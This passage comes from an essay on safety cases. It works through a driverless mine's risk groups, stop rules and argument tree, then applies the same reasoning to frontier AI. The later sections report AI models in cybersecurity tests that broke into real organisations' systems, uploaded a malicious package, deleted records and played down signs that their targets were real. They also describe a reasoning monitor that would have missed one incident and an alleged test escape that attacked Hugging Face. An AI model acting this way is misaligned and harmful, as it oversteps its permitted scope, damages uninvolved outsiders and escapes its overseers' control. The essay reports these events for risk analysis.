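| Large accident | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.033 |

Only the large accident can reverse the result by itself, so it should get most of the research budget. The other three would reverse it only if all of them were at their worst at the same time, which would bring the total to 0.027.

A safety case should test each group's risk as well as the total, because the total can fall while one group's risk rises past what HSE would tolerate. Recovery workers face a yearly risk of 4 in 10,000, or 8 in 10,000 at worst. Both figures are below the limit of 1 in 1,000 but far too high to ignore, so the mine must keep looking for practicable ways to reduce the risk. The road users' added risk is 1 in 2 million, which HSE would regard as broadly acceptable, but at worst it is 1 in 500,000, which HSE would not. Meeting these limits doesn't settle whether it is fair for a group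 to be worse off than before.

The rare disaster needs a third test. Engineers often scale HSE's limit in proportion to the number of deaths, so an accident that kills 20 people should happen no more than once in 2,000 years. The best estimate, once in 10,000 years, passes this test easily, but the worst, once in 1,000 years, fails it. HSE's principles support testing disasters separately, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

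### Accepting, monitoring and stopping

Someone has to accept each risk that remains. Ryan and colleagues describe the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that nobody can work out who was responsible for the result. They suggest looking for the person who is answerable, meaning the person others can properly ask to justify a decision. An AI system can't be answerable in this sense, even when it causes harm. The person who is answerable may have a good justification and deserve no blame.

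The mine's manager can accept a risk on the company's behalf, but not on behalf of the 2,000 people who use the public road. A regulator or the road authority has to make that decision, and the safety case should name the official who made it. After an accident, lawyers may use the safety case to establish who knew about a danger. This gives managers a reason to assess risks carefully, though it may also tempt some to write vaguely.

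Deaths are too rare to show whether the estimates were right, so the owner needs to monitor something more common. Suppose the case assumes that a truck moves unexpectedly while someone is beside it no more than once in 10,000 recoveries, and that the mine carries out 6,000 recoveries a year (both figures are invented). The mine should then expect at most 0.6 such events a year. The owner could decide to stop the fleet after two events in a year, or after three:

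| Stop the fleet after | Chance of a false alarm in a year, if the assumption is right | Chance of stopping within a year, if the true rate is five times as high |
|---|---|---|
| Two events | 12% | 80% |
| Three events | 2% | 58% |

Stopping after two events protects technicians better but loses the company more production. The owner should choose the number before the trucks start work, because after a second event someone can always argue for waiting to see whether there is a third.

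The rule also has to specify how the fleet stops. If 100 trucks stop where they are, technicians may have to recover them all, which is the work the rule is meant to make safer. Unless driving itself is the danger, the trucks should finish their trips and park. Any technician should be able to halt a truck without asking permission.

### The argument for the invented mine

The owner can now set out the argument as a tree, in which each claim depends on those indented below it. The evidence is invented too.

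- People affected by the mine are safer with driverless trucks than they were with drivers.
  - 1\. The comparison includes everyone whose risk changes. *Evidence needed:* gate records, contractors' hours and traffic counts on the public road, which an outsider has checked.
  - 2\. Expected deaths are lower than before.
    - 2.1. A truck can't move while a technician is working on it. *Evidence needed:* tests of the power switch, and observations that technicians use it at night and under pressure.
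    - 2.2. The trucks avoid people and vehicles at least as well as the drivers did. *Evidence needed:* trials in dust and darkness, and near misses per hour before and after.
    - 2.3. Each of the drivers' other safeguards has a working replacement. *Evidence needed:* results of fire drills and inspections.
  - 3\. Each group's remaining risk is tolerable and as low as is reasonably practicable. *Evidence needed:* an estimate for each group, and the cost of every measure that the owner rejected.
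  - 4\. An accident that kills 20 people happens less than once in 2,000 years.
    - 4.1. Staff would detect a faulty software update before it reached more than ten trucks. *Evidence needed:* the log of past updates. **This claim fails:** the log shows that all 100 trucks receive every update on the same night.
    - 4.2. An intruder in the office network can't control the trucks. *Evidence needed:* an attempted break-in by an independent team.

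The failure of claim 4.1 removes the support for claim 4, and therefore for the main claim. It also weakens claim 2, because the total stays below 0.025 only if the large accident is rare. It doesn't prove that the mine is more dangerous than before. An owner who considered only the drivers' safety would not have checked the update log.

Sending each update to a few trucks first would lower the beta factor and could make claim 4.1 true. But it would also delay security fixes, so claim 4.2 would have to be checked again. Until the change is in place, the owner can make only a narrower claim, for example that fewer people are likely to die in ordinary truck accidents.

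Even a complete tree would show only that the mine is safer than before. The owner would also have to consider other options to meet the ALARP test, such as keeping the drivers and fitting automatic brakes. HSE expects the employer to choose the option with the lowest remaining risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate.

### What safety cases for frontier AI cover

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, have no single workplace, so it is harder to list the people they could affect. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) still proposes that companies write safety cases for these models, because the models may pose severe risks to society. It also proposes that governments consider using the cases to check compliance with future rules. Feakins and colleagues work through a basic example with two hazardous events. In one, a model has capabilities that could help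 someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the other, a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

Most victims of such events would be outsiders, so these safety cases do cover harm to the public. But they mainly address catastrophes, which put nearly everyone at risk. Smaller harms to particular outsiders are easier to miss.

OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework has a similar limit. It deals with systemic risks under the EU's AI Act and catastrophic risks under California law, which defines a catastrophic risk as one incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get around human oversight. If a model broke into a small company's computers during a test, the harm would probably be far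 below California's threshold.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, deals with that kind of harm more directly. It describes safeguards for research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out. It has also held back models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

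These measures protect outsiders, because a model that can't reach the internet can't attack anyone's website. But OpenAI organises the account by stage and safeguard, not by who might be harmed. A list of the groups at risk would make it easier to see whether a stage leaves anyone unprotected. Outsiders also have little say in what they learn after an incident. Employees can propose that OpenAI disclose it, and the company's own Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

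The account also shows why a stop rule needs to cover people's decisions as well as the technical switch. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took about another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A faster switch would have saved little of that time. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

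### When a test reaches real companies

Developers test whether a model can break into computers so that they can add safeguards before release. The target risk is that someone will use the released model to attack the public. In 2026 some of these tests themselves harmed outsiders. In Graham and Wiener's terms, this is a risk transfer.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a fuller assessment. The models were supposed to find hidden information on a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

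- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because the names were similar. It downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real.
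- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abandon the task.

The death count for all four incidents would be zero, so a safety case for such tests has to include other harms, such as stolen data and lost records. It also has to cover harm to people outside the companies that the models entered. The people whose data Opus 4.7 downloaded had no connection with the test, and neither did the owners of the 15 systems.

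For the tests, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released models, which is standard practice when measuring what a model can do. That left isolation from the internet as the main protection for outsiders. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so the supplier was the coupling factor. A list of the removed safeguards and their replacements would have shown how much depended on one network setting.

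The models' own judgement was a poor substitute. Anthropic concluded that they had played down evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a later simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the PyPI incident because that reasoning led it to classify the test as a simulation. It would therefore have failed for the same reason as the model. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably catch this behaviour.

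Serious incidents were rare in the tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found six test runs, or one in 23,500, that were involved in the three incidents it disclosed in July. At that rate, a million similar runs would include about 43 involved in serious incidents. The rate among runs with a working internet connection may be higher, because some of the runs searched may have been offline. The first search also missed some connected runs, including the one behind the fourth incident.

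Developers still need to test their models, because releasing them without knowing what they can do could put far more people at risk. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Reliable isolation would be a risk-superior change, since it would protect outsiders and still let developers measure the models. But it would not suit every test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. A test like that needs a specific list of permitted targets and someone who can stop it at once.

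OpenAI faces a lawsuit over a similar event. In July 2026 its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. It also alleges that OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack. The state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, Hugging Face detected an attack that OpenAI's own monitoring should have caught.

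### Is the count too uncertain?

Critics can fairly object that some of the figures are little more than guesses, so a table of them may look more reliable than it is. HSE's principles state that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences, which are the most likely to reverse the result.

But an owner who counts only the drivers is implicitly estimating zero change in risk for everyone else. Even a very wide range would be a better estimate. If that range includes both a gain and a loss in safety, the owner can honestly claim only that the mine may be safer.

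The objection is stronger for frontier AI, where nobody can put a useful range on the chance of some catastrophes. The count can still show who is exposed and which safeguards are gone, but the decision has to depend more on measures that work whatever the probability, such as isolating tests or limiting how many machines receive an update at once.

### Is it too expensive?

A full safety case takes months of skilled work, which a farmer with one drone can't afford. HSE doesn't expect one. The effort should match the risk, and an employer who follows recognised good practice rarely has to calculate everyday risks from scratch. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest reference cases that companies in the same industry could adapt. But a company may copy the list of groups from a reference case without checking who is on its own site.

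For a large mine, the cost is easier to justify. Suppose the study costs $200,000 and the owner values preventing one death at $10 million (both figures are invented). The study is worth its cost if it leads to changes that prevent 0.02 expected deaths, or 0.002 a year for ten years. Reducing the recovery workers' risk by a third would be enough, but the study might find nothing to improve.

### Is it a pretext for delay?

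A company that makes conventional trucks, or a union that wants to protect drivers' jobs, could demand study after study while people keep dying in cabs. Opponents of regulation have misused risk-risk analysis in this way.

The best protection is to treat delay as one of the options and count the deaths expected under it. Suppose the owner sees an 80 per cent chance that automation would save 0.010 lives a year and a 20 per cent chance that it would cost 0.008, and the mine has 20 years left to run (the probabilities and the lifetime are invented). Automating at once would save 0.128 lives on average. If the owner waited for a one-year study that showed which case was true, and automated only if that would save lives, the average saving would be 0.152. The study would be worth waiting for if it took less than four years.

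A longer study would lead to more deaths than it prevented, and so would one unlikely to change the decision. If the owner could learn as much by running a few driverless trucks in a closed part of the mine, and could easily bring the drivers back, a trial would be better than waiting or automating everything. The case for delay is also weaker where the evidence is already good, as it is for Waymo's record on injuries. A regulator who asks for more time should therefore state what the extra evidence could change and how many people are likely to be hurt before it arrives.
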